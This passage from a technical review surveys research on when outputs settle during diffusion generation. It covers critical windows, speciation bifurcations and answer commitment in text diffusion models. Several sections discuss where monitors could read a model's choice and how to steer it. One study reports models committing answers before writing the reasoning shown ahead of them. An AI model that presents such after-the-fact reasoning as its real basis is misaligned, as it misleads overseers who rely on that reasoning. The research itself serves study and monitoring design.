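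Gaussian noise also limits the depth of the tree. It shrinks all distances at the same rate, so many distinctions of similar size are settled at the same time. A text written from left to right, by contrast, can have a separate window for nearly every word. Li and colleagues speculate that this may let autoregressive models learn more complex hierarchies.

When a model generates two linked outputs, such as a video and its soundtrack, their shared features may settle at a different time from their differences. In *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models*, Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and Chen (2026) analyzed a simplified model in which two outputs influence each other with a fixed strength. The shared features settle first, and they call the interval before the differences settle a synchronization gap. In tests with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap appeared when they linked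 the two digits, and its width changed with the strength of the link. Noise added during the gap mainly disturbed the differences, which had not yet settled. They suggest that the gap could explain why the parts of a multimodal output are sometimes out of sync, but they have not tested this explanation on a real video model.

### What the theory leaves out

Anyone applying these results has to name the alternatives in advance, but the data may not divide along those lines. Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, tested pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They took 1,000 images per class, reduced each image to 30 numbers, and tracked the peaks of the noised distribution, where noisy images are most concentrated, as the noise fell.

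For trousers and sneakers, the first split separated the two classes. Its direction was almost parallel to the line between the average trouser and the average sneaker (cosine 0.996). For pullovers and coats, the cosine was only 0.23, and both resulting peaks mixed the classes, at about 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, because coats varied more among themselves than they differed from pullovers. An experimenter who took a sudden change at that noise level for the choice between a pullover and a coat would have been wrong.

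Li and colleagues' theorem is also limited to the sampler's own distribution, meaning what the model generates, whatever the training data contained. This is useful for safety work, which is concerned with the model's outputs, but it means that windows measured at one sampler setting may not hold at another.

The theorem assumes that regeneration draws from the correct probabilities given the noised output. Guided samplers don't meet this assumption exactly because, as Premkumar points out, guided predictions don't correspond to any known process of adding noise. Most text-to-image systems use guidance, so the theorem can suggest why they have critical windows, but anyone who needs to locate those windows has to measure them with guidance switched on.

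Finally, a window's location doesn't identify what makes the choice. An engineer who knows that the choice of cat or dog settles between s = 16 and s = 3.9 still doesn't know which part of the network's prediction to read or change. Causin and Marta make this criticism of the earlier theory, and their own work partly addresses it.

### A new peak usually appears beside the old one

At high noise, the noised distribution of two equal clusters has a single peak halfway between them. As the noise falls, that peak flattens and splits into two, one moving towards each cluster. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of its diagram. For the clusters at |m| = 10, the split happens at s = 9.95, which is again where r = 1.

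When the data lack exact mirror symmetry, speciation is typically a fold bifurcation. The existing peak survives and drifts towards one of the classes, while a second peak appears some distance away, together with a saddle point between the two. Most earlier theory treated speciation as a pitchfork bifurcation, which Causin and Marta showed in November 2026 requires exact mirror symmetry.

Both Fashion-MNIST pairs gave folds, but both became pitchforks when Causin and Marta made the data exactly symmetric by adding a mirror image of every data point. The barrier between the peaks also grows at a different rate for each type once the noise variance s² drops below its critical value. It should grow as the size of that drop to the power 1.5 for a fold, and as its square for a pitchfork. The measured exponents were 1.50 and 2.00.

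In a fold, the original peak becomes the peak for one class, and a new peak forms for the other. The first class doesn't necessarily get more images, because each class's share depends on how many states lead to it as well as on where the peaks are. But the fold does complicate the idea of a single moment of decision. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes the time when an individual image becomes committed to a class from the time when new peaks appear. The second time has two versions, because a new peak can form elsewhere while the original is still intact. All of these times fall at nearly the same noise level in the symmetric two-cluster example, but they may not in real data, so a paper that reports a "speciation time" should state which one it measured.

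At the fold, to a first approximation, only one component of an error in the network's prediction shifts the noise level of the split. This is the component along the critical direction, in which the new peak separates from the pass. When Causin and Marta added a constant error along that direction for trousers and sneakers, the critical value of s² moved by about 264 times the size of the error. An error of the same size at right angles to that direction had practically no effect.

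They then trained six small networks on the same pair. Two had overall errors of only 4 to 5 percent, but most of each error lay along the critical direction, and their distributions did not form a second peak at any noise level tested. The other four had errors of about 1 percent, and their distributions formed a second peak at values of s² between 20.0 and 22.9, close to the correct value of 20.5. A model with a low average error can therefore still handle a particular choice incorrectly.

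The critical direction is an obvious place to intervene for someone who wants to influence a choice, and it can be computed for small datasets. It is an open question whether this works in a full-size image generator. Causin and Marta analysed the peaks at one fixed noise level at a time, while a real sampler moves through many levels and may not follow the peaks closely. They also used only pairs of classes and 30 dimensions.

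## Whether the image findings carry over to text diffusion

Image features settle within limited ranges of noise levels, and large features tend to settle before small ones. Text features should also settle within limited ranges, because any kind of noise removes information gradually. The order is less likely to carry over, because in images it depends on how much variance each feature accounts for, and words have no direct equivalent of that variance.

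Every feature of a text has to settle by the end of generation, because the finished text either has it or doesn't. Let p be the probability that the finished text will have the feature, given the text so far. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) point out in *Commitment Before Realization* that, in masked diffusion, p at any step equals the average of its possible values at the next step, so it can't drift up or down on average. If three texts in ten have the feature, p starts at 0.3. In 30% of runs it ends at 1, and in the rest it ends at 0. This doesn't determine when p settles, since it could jump at a single step or change slowly over the whole run. Zhou and colleagues leave the timing to experiments, along with whether real text meets the conditions of Li and colleagues' theorem on critical windows.

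### Repetition takes the place of variance

*Diffusion language models* (2023) explains that image diffusion fills in low spatial frequencies first and adds the high ones later. Tokens have no such frequencies because their numbers in the vocabulary are only labels. Token 4,000 isn't brighter or larger than token 17, and no sentence is a blurred version of another.

In masked text, when a feature is fixed depends instead on how many words reveal it. Suppose a 100-word text contains 20 words, any one of which is enough to show that the topic is cooking. With 90 percent of the words masked at random, at least one of the 20 is visible 88 percent of the time, but a single "not" that reverses the text's meaning is visible only 10 percent of the time. A rerun from this state will therefore usually keep the topic, but whether it keeps the "not" is mostly chance, unless other words imply it. The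 chance that the "not" is visible rises linearly as words are unmasked, so there is no narrow window in which this feature is fixed.

This would put the topic before the details, much as in images. However, the calculation assumes that the decoder fills positions in random order, but most decoders start with the positions where the model is most confident. If the topic words are hard to guess, the decoder may fill them in late.

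Gaussian text diffusion is closer to image diffusion, because the variance rule applies to word embeddings. But the variance of a feature depends on where the embedding places the words. If it places "hot" and "cold" far apart, the choice between them will settle earlier than if it places them close together.

### Speciation and collapse in data made of bits

The theory of speciation and collapse assumed Gaussian noise, but *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) works out both transitions for uniform diffusion with a vocabulary of two tokens.

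In their model, each data point is a row of N values, all +1 or −1. In one class, each value is +1 with probability (1 + m)/2, and in the other class, it is −1 with that probability. Each step of noise flips every value with probability β/2. After t steps, a share c = (1 − β)^t of the values still have their original content, and the rest are random. Speciation happens when

c² · Λ = 1, so t_S = log Λ / (2β)

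Λ is again the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, and is about N · m² for two equally common classes. The rule is the same as for images, with c in place of √a_t.

Suppose there are 10,000 values and m is 0.2, so each value points to the right class 60 percent of the time. Then Λ is about 400, and the class settles when roughly 5 percent of the values still have their original content. Takahashi and colleagues don't cover masked diffusion, but the same calculation can be done for it. In a masked model, the unmasked values are known to be genuine, so only about 25 of them, or 0.25 percent, are needed to settle the class. The same choice can therefore settle at very different nominal noise levels in the two kinds of model.

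To check the formula, they calculated how often two reruns from the same noisy state end in the same class. For equal classes, the curves for different values of N crossed at the predicted time. At that crossing, the reruns agreed in 77 percent of cases, nearly the same as the 78 percent for r = 1 in the two-cluster example.

The formula is less accurate for rare classes. When one class made up 90 percent of the data, the reruns already agreed 96.7 percent of the time at the predicted moment, although two unrelated samples would agree only 82 percent of the time. The derivation neglects a term that appears when the classes are unequal, and the error grows as one class gets rarer. For a class that makes up one output in a thousand, the formula puts speciation at an r of about 16. But at r = 3, the log-odds from the evidence already average 18 with a standard deviation of 6, and 6.9 is enough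 to outweigh the initial odds of 999 to 1. The formula is therefore unsuitable for choosing a noise level at which to look for a rare kind of harmful text, because it would pick a moment long after the decision.

Takahashi and colleagues also trained a discrete diffusion model on black-and-white images of the handwritten digits 1 and 8. With 500 steps, the formula predicted speciation at step 294, counting up from the clean image, and the paths of the two digits separated at about that point. However, the researchers specified which digit to draw, so the test shows when the two groups of images begin to look different but not when a model would choose between them. They also calculated the rerun agreement for three pairs of digits from the training images, without using the trained model. The three curves crossed at the predicted time.

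Collapse onto a single training example also has a discrete version. To avoid it until the end of generation, the number of training examples has to exceed

exp(N · H), where H = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) and q = (1 + m)/2

Even for 100 values with m = 0.5, that is about 10^24 examples. As with images, this applies only to a model that fits its training set exactly.

Takahashi and colleagues tested collapse without a trained network. They calculated the transition from data on 3,000 films in the MovieLens dataset, each described by 1,128 yes-or-no tags. They chose tags because strong correlations make collapse hard to observe in datasets like the handwritten digits. Text also has strong correlations, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Their paper is good evidence that speciation doesn't require Gaussian noise, but they leave larger vocabularies and interacting variables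 to future work, so it isn't evidence about language.

### Words that change together

The best evidence of a transition in real text comes from a follow-up to the ImageNet experiment. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) took 300 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia. They masked a share of the tokens at random and had MDLM, a masked diffusion model, fill them in. They did this 50 times per passage at each noise level.

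Instead of asking whether some feature had survived, they looked at which tokens changed in the same reruns. Let σ_i be +1 if token i changed and −1 if it didn't, and let C_ij be the covariance of σ_i and σ_j across the reruns. Their measure, the susceptibility, is

χ = (sum of C_ij over all pairs) / (sum of C_ii)

If every token changes independently, χ is 1. If tokens always change in blocks of four, χ is 4.

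With few masks, only isolated words changed. As more of the text was masked, clusters of words began to change together, over distances that peaked at seven or eight tokens when about 60 percent of the text was masked.

Sclocchi and colleagues had predicted such a peak from a simple artificial grammar. The grammar starts with one symbol, the class, and repeatedly replaces each symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols until it reaches the visible tokens. Several different pairs can stand for the same symbol. When few tokens are masked, the others still determine the higher-level symbols, so a rerun can only swap one equivalent pair for another. Near the transition, a rerun sometimes replaces a symbol high in the tree, which changes everything below it at once. With even more masking, nearly every rerun replaces the high-level symbols, so little variation is left for the tokens to share. In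 simulations of masked diffusion with 512 tokens, the peak came at 30 percent masked, which was also where reruns stopped preserving the class.

They repeated the experiment on 344 ImageNet photographs with 128 reruns each, comparing 49 patches per picture using an image encoder. The changes were most strongly linked between 60 and 70 percent of the way to pure noise, again where the class changed. (The closeness to the 60 percent for text means little, since one figure counts timesteps and the other counts masks.)

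Sclocchi and colleagues tested whether any data with correlated neighbours would produce such a peak. They analysed a random field, in which nearby values resemble each other but nothing is built from parts. The linked changes in this field kept growing all the way to pure noise, even though the field follows the frequency rule, with noise removing its fine patterns first. A peak at intermediate noise therefore points to another kind of structure, in which high-level features are things like the parts of an object or a sentence. So text could have a coarse-to-fine order that runs from the abstract to the specific and doesn't depend on frequencies.

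The text experiment doesn't show what changes at the peak. In the grammar and the photographs, the researchers could check that the peak coincided with a change of class, but they had no class labels for the text passages. Seven or eight tokens is also about the length of a phrase, much shorter than a 128-token passage with a single topic. For text, they added up correlations only to a distance of about ten tokens, to avoid a distortion caused by masking a fixed share of the tokens, so the measure couldn't have detected a much larger block. The result supports a transition in masked text, but it doesn't show that the topic settles when 60 percent of the tokens are still masked.

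### How narrow the windows are in each kind of text diffusion

In their comparison of masked, uniform and Gaussian diffusion on random strings of bits, Chen and Wang (September 2026) also worked out how the width of the critical window depends on the strings' length d. The model has to generate one string from a fixed list of them, called codewords. The list contains only a small fraction of the possible strings, but the number of codewords still grows exponentially with d.

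For example, suppose a string is one of 2^295 codewords, each 1,024 bits long. With 285 bits visible, about a thousand codewords still fit, and each hidden bit looks like a coin flip. With about 20 more bits visible, 305 in all, the chance that any wrong codeword still fits is about one in a thousand, so the other 719 bits are practically certain.

In uniform diffusion, the noise flips bits without marking them, and the number of flips varies by chance from run to run. At the same noise level, some noisy strings therefore identify their codeword and others don't, which spreads the window out. Gaussian noise has a similar effect. Chen and Wang proved that the window covers a share of the noise range of order log(d)/d in masked diffusion and √(log(d)/d) in the other two. Ignoring constants, that gives:

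| Length d | Masked | Uniform and Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.2% | 15% |
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 4,096 | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Their simulation measures how quickly the probability of the correct codeword rises from 0.2 to 0.8. In masked diffusion, this rise takes between three and four visible bits, whatever the length, according to the formula behind the simulation. A decoder that fills eight positions per step can therefore pass through the whole rise in a single step.

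The narrow window appears only if the experimenter counts the visible tokens. If each of 1,024 tokens has an independent 71 percent chance of being masked, the number of visible tokens varies by about 15 either way, which would hide a window of three or four tokens. It is therefore better to fix the exact number of masks in a regeneration experiment.

A coarse set of noise levels can also miss such a window. If masked text is tested at every 5 percent, the levels are 51 tokens apart, so the feature would be undecided at one level and settled at the next. Halving the gap three times would narrow it to about six tokens. A narrow window gives a monitor very little warning, because there is almost nothing to read before the window and the outcome is settled after it.

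Chen and Wang mainly studied how many model calls it takes to generate a codeword. Their sampler isn't given the length of the list, so it has to search for the window. With uniform or Gaussian diffusion, the number of calls grows roughly as √d. With masked diffusion, some models require on the order of d/log d calls, and a sampler that makes far fewer almost never produces a valid codeword. The cause here is the narrower window, rather than the inability to revise tokens that is often used to explain masked diffusion's limits. The proof uses a worst-case model, whose errors are small on average but placed to hide the useful information outside the window. Chen and Wang caution against treating the result as a ranking, since masked diffusion has other advantages, such as generating tokens in any order.

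Codewords are also very different from sentences. They have no grammar or topic, and 200 visible bits are almost no help in predicting the next one, whereas a few words of English are often enough to predict the rest of a phrase. The choice differs in kind too, because picking one string from an enormous list resembles collapse more than speciation. When m is zero, meaning that the data have no classes, Takahashi and colleagues' condition for collapse reduces to Chen and Wang's formula for the centre of the window.

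Features such as topic or tone divide texts into a few large groups, and many words each give weak evidence about them. With the earlier value of m = 0.2, a masked model's best guess between two classes rises from 69 percent correct at about 6 visible tokens to 98 percent at 100. In a text of 1,024 tokens, that transition takes up 9 percent of the noise range, more than ten times the 0.7 percent in the table. Until someone measures the width for a particular feature in real text, a monitor's designer should allow for both a narrow transition and a wide one.

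### The order in which properties of a text emerge

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) studied when linguistic properties become readable, stable and causally important. Lu took Wikipedia passages of 10 to 25 tokens, masked 40 percent of each, and had LLaDA-8B-Base fill the gaps in 32 steps. Lu ran the experiment three times with different random seeds, each time using 1,000 passages to train probes and 200 to test them.

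At every step, three linear probes read the last layer's activations at the masked positions. One predicted the part of speech, another a rough word type (such as a name, a number or punctuation), and the third the exact word.

| Property | Accuracy at the first step | Accuracy at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Rough word type | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact word | 13.4% | 15.5% |

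The table gives hardly any evidence that the properties emerge one after another. Lu describes the pattern as coarse-to-fine because the broad categories are easier to read than the exact word, but they are easier at every step. None of the three accuracies rises by more than 2.5 points, and for part of speech the rise is smaller than the variation between runs.

The flat curves aren't surprising, since 60 percent of each passage was visible from the start. Anyone who sees "the ___ barked" can guess that the gap is a noun. The experiment covers only the later part of generation, so anything that settles between fully masked and 40 percent masked text had settled before the experiment began.

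The gap between broad categories and exact words also looks larger than it really is. The word probe had to choose among about 3,400 words, and it couldn't get a third of the words in the test set right because they never appeared in its training set. On words that did appear there, its final accuracy was 23.4 percent. The probe's target was also the word in the original passage, but the model may have settled on a different word that fits equally well.

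Lu measures stability by the step after which the model's best guess at a position no longer changes. Numbers stabilized first, after 3.4 steps on average, followed by nouns (4.1), verbs (4.5), function words such as "the" (4.9) and punctuation (5.0). This order recurred in all three runs, but the first and last averages differ by less than two steps out of 32. The commitment policy can also influence the order, because a guess can't change once the decoder has written the word.

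A stable guess can still be wrong. In one run that Lu examined closely, guesses that were stable from the first step matched the original word 62 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for those that became stable between steps 5 and 9. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy also grew during the run, from 3 percentage points to about 42, so a monitor that relies on confidence would need a different threshold at each step.

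To test causal importance, Lu re-masked a fifth of the filled-in words at a chosen step and let the model continue. Final accuracy fell by about 1 point when Lu did this at the start and by about 11 points between steps 15 and 18. Lu concludes that the middle of the run is the most sensitive. However, nearly all of that damage was to the re-masked words, and the other words lost only 0.03 points. Re-masking at step 2 did less damage overall, 3.1 points, but almost all of it was to other words. An early word therefore influences the rest of the text more than a later one does, which fits the image evidence that early disturbances change the layout and late ones change only details.

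The position of the peak isn't stable either. When Lu masked half of each passage at the start instead of 40 percent, the peak moved to the last of the 32 steps. In a run with 16 steps, it also came at the last step. The peak in the middle of the run therefore depends on this set-up and isn't a guide to where a monitor should look.

Lu's order bears little resemblance to the order in images, which is layout, then content, then detail. If grammar is the layout of a sentence, the function words and punctuation that hold it together came last, after the content. Calling them "detail" would make the orders match, but the match would then depend mostly on the choice of label. A fairer comparison would start from fully masked text and track features of the whole answer, such as its language, topic and format, by rerunning generation from saved states.

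Zhou and colleagues come closer to that. They tested LLaDA-Instruct on 13 kinds of task, with 200 prompts each, that required the answer to contain certain words, have a certain structure, or meet a similar condition. Each answer began as 64 masked tokens. They used classifier-free guidance up to a chosen point, then switched it off and let the model finish with the prompt alone. They tried seven switching points, between 5 and 60 percent of the way through the run.

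Many prompts succeeded without any guidance, and some did worse with it. Where guidance helped, most of the benefit often came early. Some prompts had a point after which guidance was no longer needed. Switching it off there kept the success rate within a preset margin of full guidance on all 13 tasks, even though many tokens were still masked. This resembles image generation, where guidance also matters most in the early steps. The result doesn't prove that the answer already met the condition at the switch, or was certain to meet it later, because the model could still use the prompt to choose the remaining words.

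For the conditions that Zhou and colleagues tested, the timing depended more on the individual prompt than on the type of condition. In images, the type of feature is a fairly good guide to the timing. A designer therefore couldn't choose one step for checking these word requirements and another for checking structure. The monitor would have to follow each answer as it develops.

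## When text diffusion models fix an answer, and whether it can be revised

A short answer, such as a number or an option letter, is one of the easiest features to follow through a run. An experimenter can record when the network's best guess at the answer first becomes right, when it stops changing, and when the decoder commits it, and these moments can be far apart.

### How early the right answer appears

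In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They recorded the first step at which the model's best guess matched the correct answer, using only the problems it eventually got right.

| How the decoder fills positions | Right guess within 25% of the steps | Within 50% |
|---|---|---|
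| Most confident first, in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" placed near the end of the text | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, in one block of 256 tokens | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The paper's best-known figures are 97 percent for GSM8K and 99 percent for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Both are the highest from any setting, and the GSM8K figure comes from decoding in random order, which works worse than confidence order. In a separate GSM8K test with 128-token answers, random order scored 63.8 percent and confidence order 71.3 percent. Block length and order change together in the table, so we can't tell from it which one makes the answer appear sooner.

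Counting the first match makes convergence look earlier than it is, because the guess may change afterwards. If a model guessed at random among four options, five independent guesses would include the right answer 76 percent of the time.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, used a stricter measure, similar to the one Lu applied to single words. They recorded the step after which the guess no longer changes, whether it is right or wrong. They tested LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that takes images, on three sets of questions about pictures. Each response had 128 tokens in a single block and took 64 steps, counted from zero.

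| Benchmark | Guess stable from step | Answer committed at step | Explanation still unwritten when the guess became stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| V*Bench | 6.4 | 23.7 | 89.4% |
| M³CoT | 0.9 | 7.6 | 98.1% |
| ScienceQA | 1.9 | 12.1 | 96.2% |

On M³CoT, the model's guess was typically stable by the second pass of the network, when it had generated almost none of the explanation, so it was answering from the question and the picture alone. Early convergence may therefore often mean that the prompt had practically settled the answer before generation began, as it would if the question were "What is two plus two?"

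When Kim and Choi cut the block length from 128 to 8 on V*Bench, the model's guess at the answer became stable at step 53.8 instead of 6.4, when only 1.7 percent of the explanation was still unwritten. Part of this delay comes from the measurement, because their records contain no guess for the answer until the decoder reaches its block. With shorter blocks, the model also predicted the answer with most of the explanation already written. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 39.8 percent compared with 41.9.

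Stability in this sense can only be known afterwards. Someone watching at step 7 can see that the guess hasn't changed for a while, but can't tell whether it will change later.

### Stopping when the guess is clear enough

Li, Zhou and colleagues used early convergence to save computation. Their decoder, Prophet, requires the answer's positions to be specified in advance. At each of these positions, it subtracts the network's raw score (logit) for the second most likely token from the score for the most likely one. It then averages these differences over the answer to get the confidence gap.

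A gap of g at one position means that the top token is e^g times as probable as the runner-up. Prophet stops if the average gap reaches 7.5 in the first third of the run, 5.0 in the middle third or 2.5 in the last third. At a single position, these gaps correspond to probability ratios of about 1,800, 150 and 12. (For GSM8K, the thresholds were 8.0, 5.0 and 3.5.) The threshold starts high because early predictions are noisy and stopping by mistake at that point would skip the most steps. When Prophet stops, it fills every remaining mask with the network's best guess, including any masks in the reasoning.

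In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the task is to find the total. Halfway through the run, the model had fixed its answer as "3", although the calculation for the white fibre was still masked.

| Benchmark | LLaDA-8B accuracy, full run → Prophet | Speedup | Dream-7B accuracy, full run → Prophet | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.1% → 54.0% | 2.34× | 67.6% → 66.1% | 2.47× |
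| GSM8K | 77.1% → 77.9% | 1.63× | 75.3% → 75.2% | 1.71× |
| HumanEval (Python) | 30.5% → 30.5% | 1.20× | 54.9% → 55.5% | 1.44× |
| Sudoku | 35.0% → 38.0% | 2.46× | 89.0% → 89.0% | 3.40× |
| WinoGrande | 73.8% → 70.5% | 1.71× | 62.5% → 62.0% | 1.45× |
| TruthfulQA | 34.4% → 46.1% | 2.31× | 55.6% → 53.2% | 1.83× |

Prophet mostly preserves accuracy, so it is a useful way to save steps, but this is weaker evidence that the answer was already fixed when Prophet stopped. On TruthfulQA, LLaDA's score rose by 11.7 points, so the early answer differed from the full run's answer on at least that share of the questions. On GSM8K, running 128 steps instead of 256 gave 76.2 percent, less than a point below the full run, so many of the steps could be skipped even without a test for convergence.

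Li, Zhou and colleagues don't recommend Prophet for open-ended text, where there may be no separate answer region and the output may not converge until late.

### When the answer is committed before the reasoning

*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) recorded when the decoder committed each token. It calls a response answer-first if the decoder commits the answer before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it. In the finished text of such a response, the reasoning comes before the answer, but the decoder wrote much of that reasoning after the answer could no longer change.

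They compared a decoder that may fill any position with one that may fill only the 16 positions starting at the leftmost mask, a restriction they call frontier gating. This is how LLaDA-8B did on 1,069 GSM8K questions:

| Instruction | Accuracy, any position | Accuracy, frontier gating | Answer-first responses, any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish with the answer | 76.9% | 82.5% | 15.9% |
| The same, plus "Let's think step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% | 24.5% |

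Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the unrestricted decoder more likely to commit the answer first, and slightly less accurate. Under the plainer instruction, frontier gating corrected 59.5 percent of the answer-first errors but only 16.4 percent of the other errors. The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, most obviously in difficulty. Answer-first responses rose from 4.5 percent on the GSM8K problems with the shortest solutions to 41.1 percent on those with the longest.

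Yeom and colleagues also varied the response length on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Each cell below gives the share of the reasoning that the unrestricted decoder committed after the answer, then the accuracy gained from frontier gating.

| Model | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 80%, +9.3 points | 77%, +8.1 | 2%, +0.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 84%, +13.0 | 80%, +6.9 | 6%, +4.9 |
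| Dream-7B | 2%, +3.2 | 2%, +2.4 | 1%, +5.3 |

With the same weights, LLaDA-8B can commit most of its reasoning after the answer or almost none of it, depending on the response length the user allows. Dream, whose training started from an autoregressive model, commits its answer late at every length. Its gain at 1,024 tokens comes largely from 54 wrong responses that filled the entire length. Without them, the gain is 1.0 point, indistinguishable from zero.

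Frontier gating changes the order of the whole text, so these gains don't prove that committing the answer early causes the harm. To test that directly, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into four-option problems and reserved one position for the option letter. They barred the decoder from filling that position until step 140 of 281. For comparison, they imposed the same delay on a reasoning token that the decoder would otherwise have committed at about the same time as the answer.

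| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Answer delay minus reasoning delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | +2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | +2.2 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | +13.9 |

In this format, committing early reduces accuracy. The comparison matches the two tokens by timing but not by influence, so delaying another influential token might help as much. Dream's large gain is also hard to interpret, because nobody has explained why its accuracy on these questions was so low to begin with.

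LLaDA-8B and Dream committed to an answer much earlier when a position was reserved for it. LLaDA-8B committed the answer letter 2 percent of the way through the run and Dream 0.7 percent, compared with 23 and 42 percent when they wrote MATH solutions freely. The questions also differed, so the format may not explain the whole change. But Dream appears to reason first in one test and answer almost immediately in the other. Saying that a model "fixes its answer at step 10" therefore means little without also giving the commitment policy and the answer format.

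By default, these decoders hold back the end-of-text token. When Yeom and colleagues removed this safeguard on GSM8K, 90.8 percent of the responses contained an answer and almost nothing else.

Frontier widths from 1 to 128 positions all beat unrestricted decoding, but committing to the answer later didn't always improve accuracy further. On two sets of Python tasks, where the answer can't be separated from the working, frontier gating made no measurable difference.

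### Giving the model new evidence halfway

Delaying the answer keeps its position masked. *The Answer Is Not the State* (Liao and Li, 2026) tested whether a masked answer is still undecided. The experiments used Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA, a newer version of LLaDA, on 150 multiple-choice HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. The prompt also contained a wrong answer, presented as a user's unverified belief.

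The response had a protected slot for evidence, 64 positions for a rationale and one for the option letter. Each run took 32 steps and went as follows:

1. Until step 20, the model wrote its rationale and its answer while the evidence slot stayed masked.
2. At step 20, the experimenters filled the slot with the correct passage, with a corrupted copy in which a wrong option replaced the answer, or with a notice that no verified passage was available.
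3. At step 24, they left the response alone, masked the letter again (an answer reset), or masked both the letter and the whole rationale (a path reset).
4. After either reset, the decoder filled the masked rationale positions first and the letter last.

Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Evidence and outcome | No reset | Answer reset | Path reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage: right answer | 41.3% | 55.6% | 96.7% |
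| Corrupted passage: right answer | 41.3% | 37.1% | 8.7% |
| Corrupted passage: the planted wrong answer | 40.0% | 51.1% | 90.0% |
| No passage: right answer | 41.3% | 42.0% | 33.6% |

Without a reset, the evidence made no difference because every model had committed to a letter before step 20. After an answer reset, the letter was masked and the correct passage was available, but the models were still wrong 44 percent of the time. In 72 percent of these runs, they wrote the same letter as before. A path reset differs only in that it also removes the old rationale, so the rationale must have kept the answer from changing.

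In the row without a passage, accuracy fell from 42.0 to 33.6 percent when the rationale was reset along with the answer, so a second attempt does not help on its own. Adjusted for this drop, the advantage of a path reset over an answer reset is 49.6 points.

The corrupted passage had nearly as strong an effect as the correct one. A path reset makes the model follow whatever evidence is present, so anyone using a reset to repair an answer needs another way to check whether the evidence is trustworthy.

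Liao and Li also transplanted rationales between runs that had received evidence at step 2. With the correct passage in view and the letter masked at step 24, models were right 70.4 percent of the time when they kept their own rationale and 54.0 percent when given one from a run that had seen the corrupted passage. Shuffling the tokens of the transplanted rationale raised accuracy to 86.2 percent. Removing the rationale raised it to 96.9 percent, so even a rationale written with the correct passage in view was worse than none. The constraint thus depends on what the rationale says, or at least on its being coherent text.

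### Free-form answers and partial resets

The effect is less general when the models write their answers in words. On 100 new questions without answer options, Liao and Li counted how often the models' answers exactly matched the correct ones after the correct passage arrived.

| Model | Answer reset | Path reset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8% | 54% | +46 points |
| iLLaDA | 4% | 67% | +63 |
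| Dream | 65% | 66% | +1 |

For Dream, masking the answer was enough to let the new evidence change it. In the other two models, the old rationale almost completely prevented this. One possible reason is that the evidence slot in this test began with a statement that no verified passage was available, so the models may have written in their rationales that the question couldn't be answered. Such a rationale might constrain the answer more than an ordinary mistaken argument would.

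A path reset is close to starting again, because it removes everything the model has written. In all 900 comparisons in the free-form test, it gave exactly the same output as having the evidence there from the beginning. Generating from scratch with the correct passage in the prompt scored 57 percent for LLaDA, 70 percent for iLLaDA and 64 percent for Dream, close to the path-reset scores.

A cheaper repair would mask only the words that hold the old answer in place. To find them, Liao and Li masked each rationale token in turn and measured how much the probability of the current answer changed. They then reset the letter together with the most influential tokens, using Dream and LLaDA on 50 development questions:

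| What they masked again, besides the letter | Accuracy with the correct passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Most influential 25% of the rationale | 49% |
| Most influential 50% | 66% |
| Most influential 75% | 70% |
| The whole rationale | 99% |

Choosing tokens this way beat choosing them at random by about 17 points when half the rationale was removed. But leaving just the 16 least influential of the 64 tokens in place still kept accuracy 29 points below that of a path reset. Redundancy would explain this. If the rationale names the wrong city twice, masking either mention alone changes little because the other remains, so both look unimportant.

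These experiments mostly used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. When the models instead sampled tokens at random (at temperature one), the advantage of the path reset on the same 50 questions, adjusted for the runs without a passage, fell from 60 points to 13.8. That is still clearly above zero, but a repair will probably help less in a system that samples.

In an earlier test on arithmetic problems, the model was given evidence at one of six steps between 2 and 20. In 395 of 600 cases it had already committed its answer, and the evidence never changed it. Where the answer was still masked, correct evidence raised Dream's accuracy by 33.7 points but lowered LLaDA's by 11.9. LLaDA's drop is only five questions out of 42, but the result doesn't suggest that LLaDA could use the evidence just because its answer was still masked.

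A plain masked model has to make the rest of the text fit the words it has already committed to, so those words can keep new evidence from changing an answer that is still masked. A blank answer position therefore doesn't guarantee that there is still time to intervene. Layout in Stable Diffusion v1.4 showed the opposite pattern, because it was readable from the first step but an early edit could still change it.

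### Predicting disagreement is easier than predicting errors

A monitor might also try to judge from a single run how reliable its answer is. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) had each of four versions of LLaDA and Dream answer 400 questions 20 times, for a total of 32,000 runs. For each run, he recorded the fraction of the output's scored tokens that the decoder had committed at 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent of the way through.

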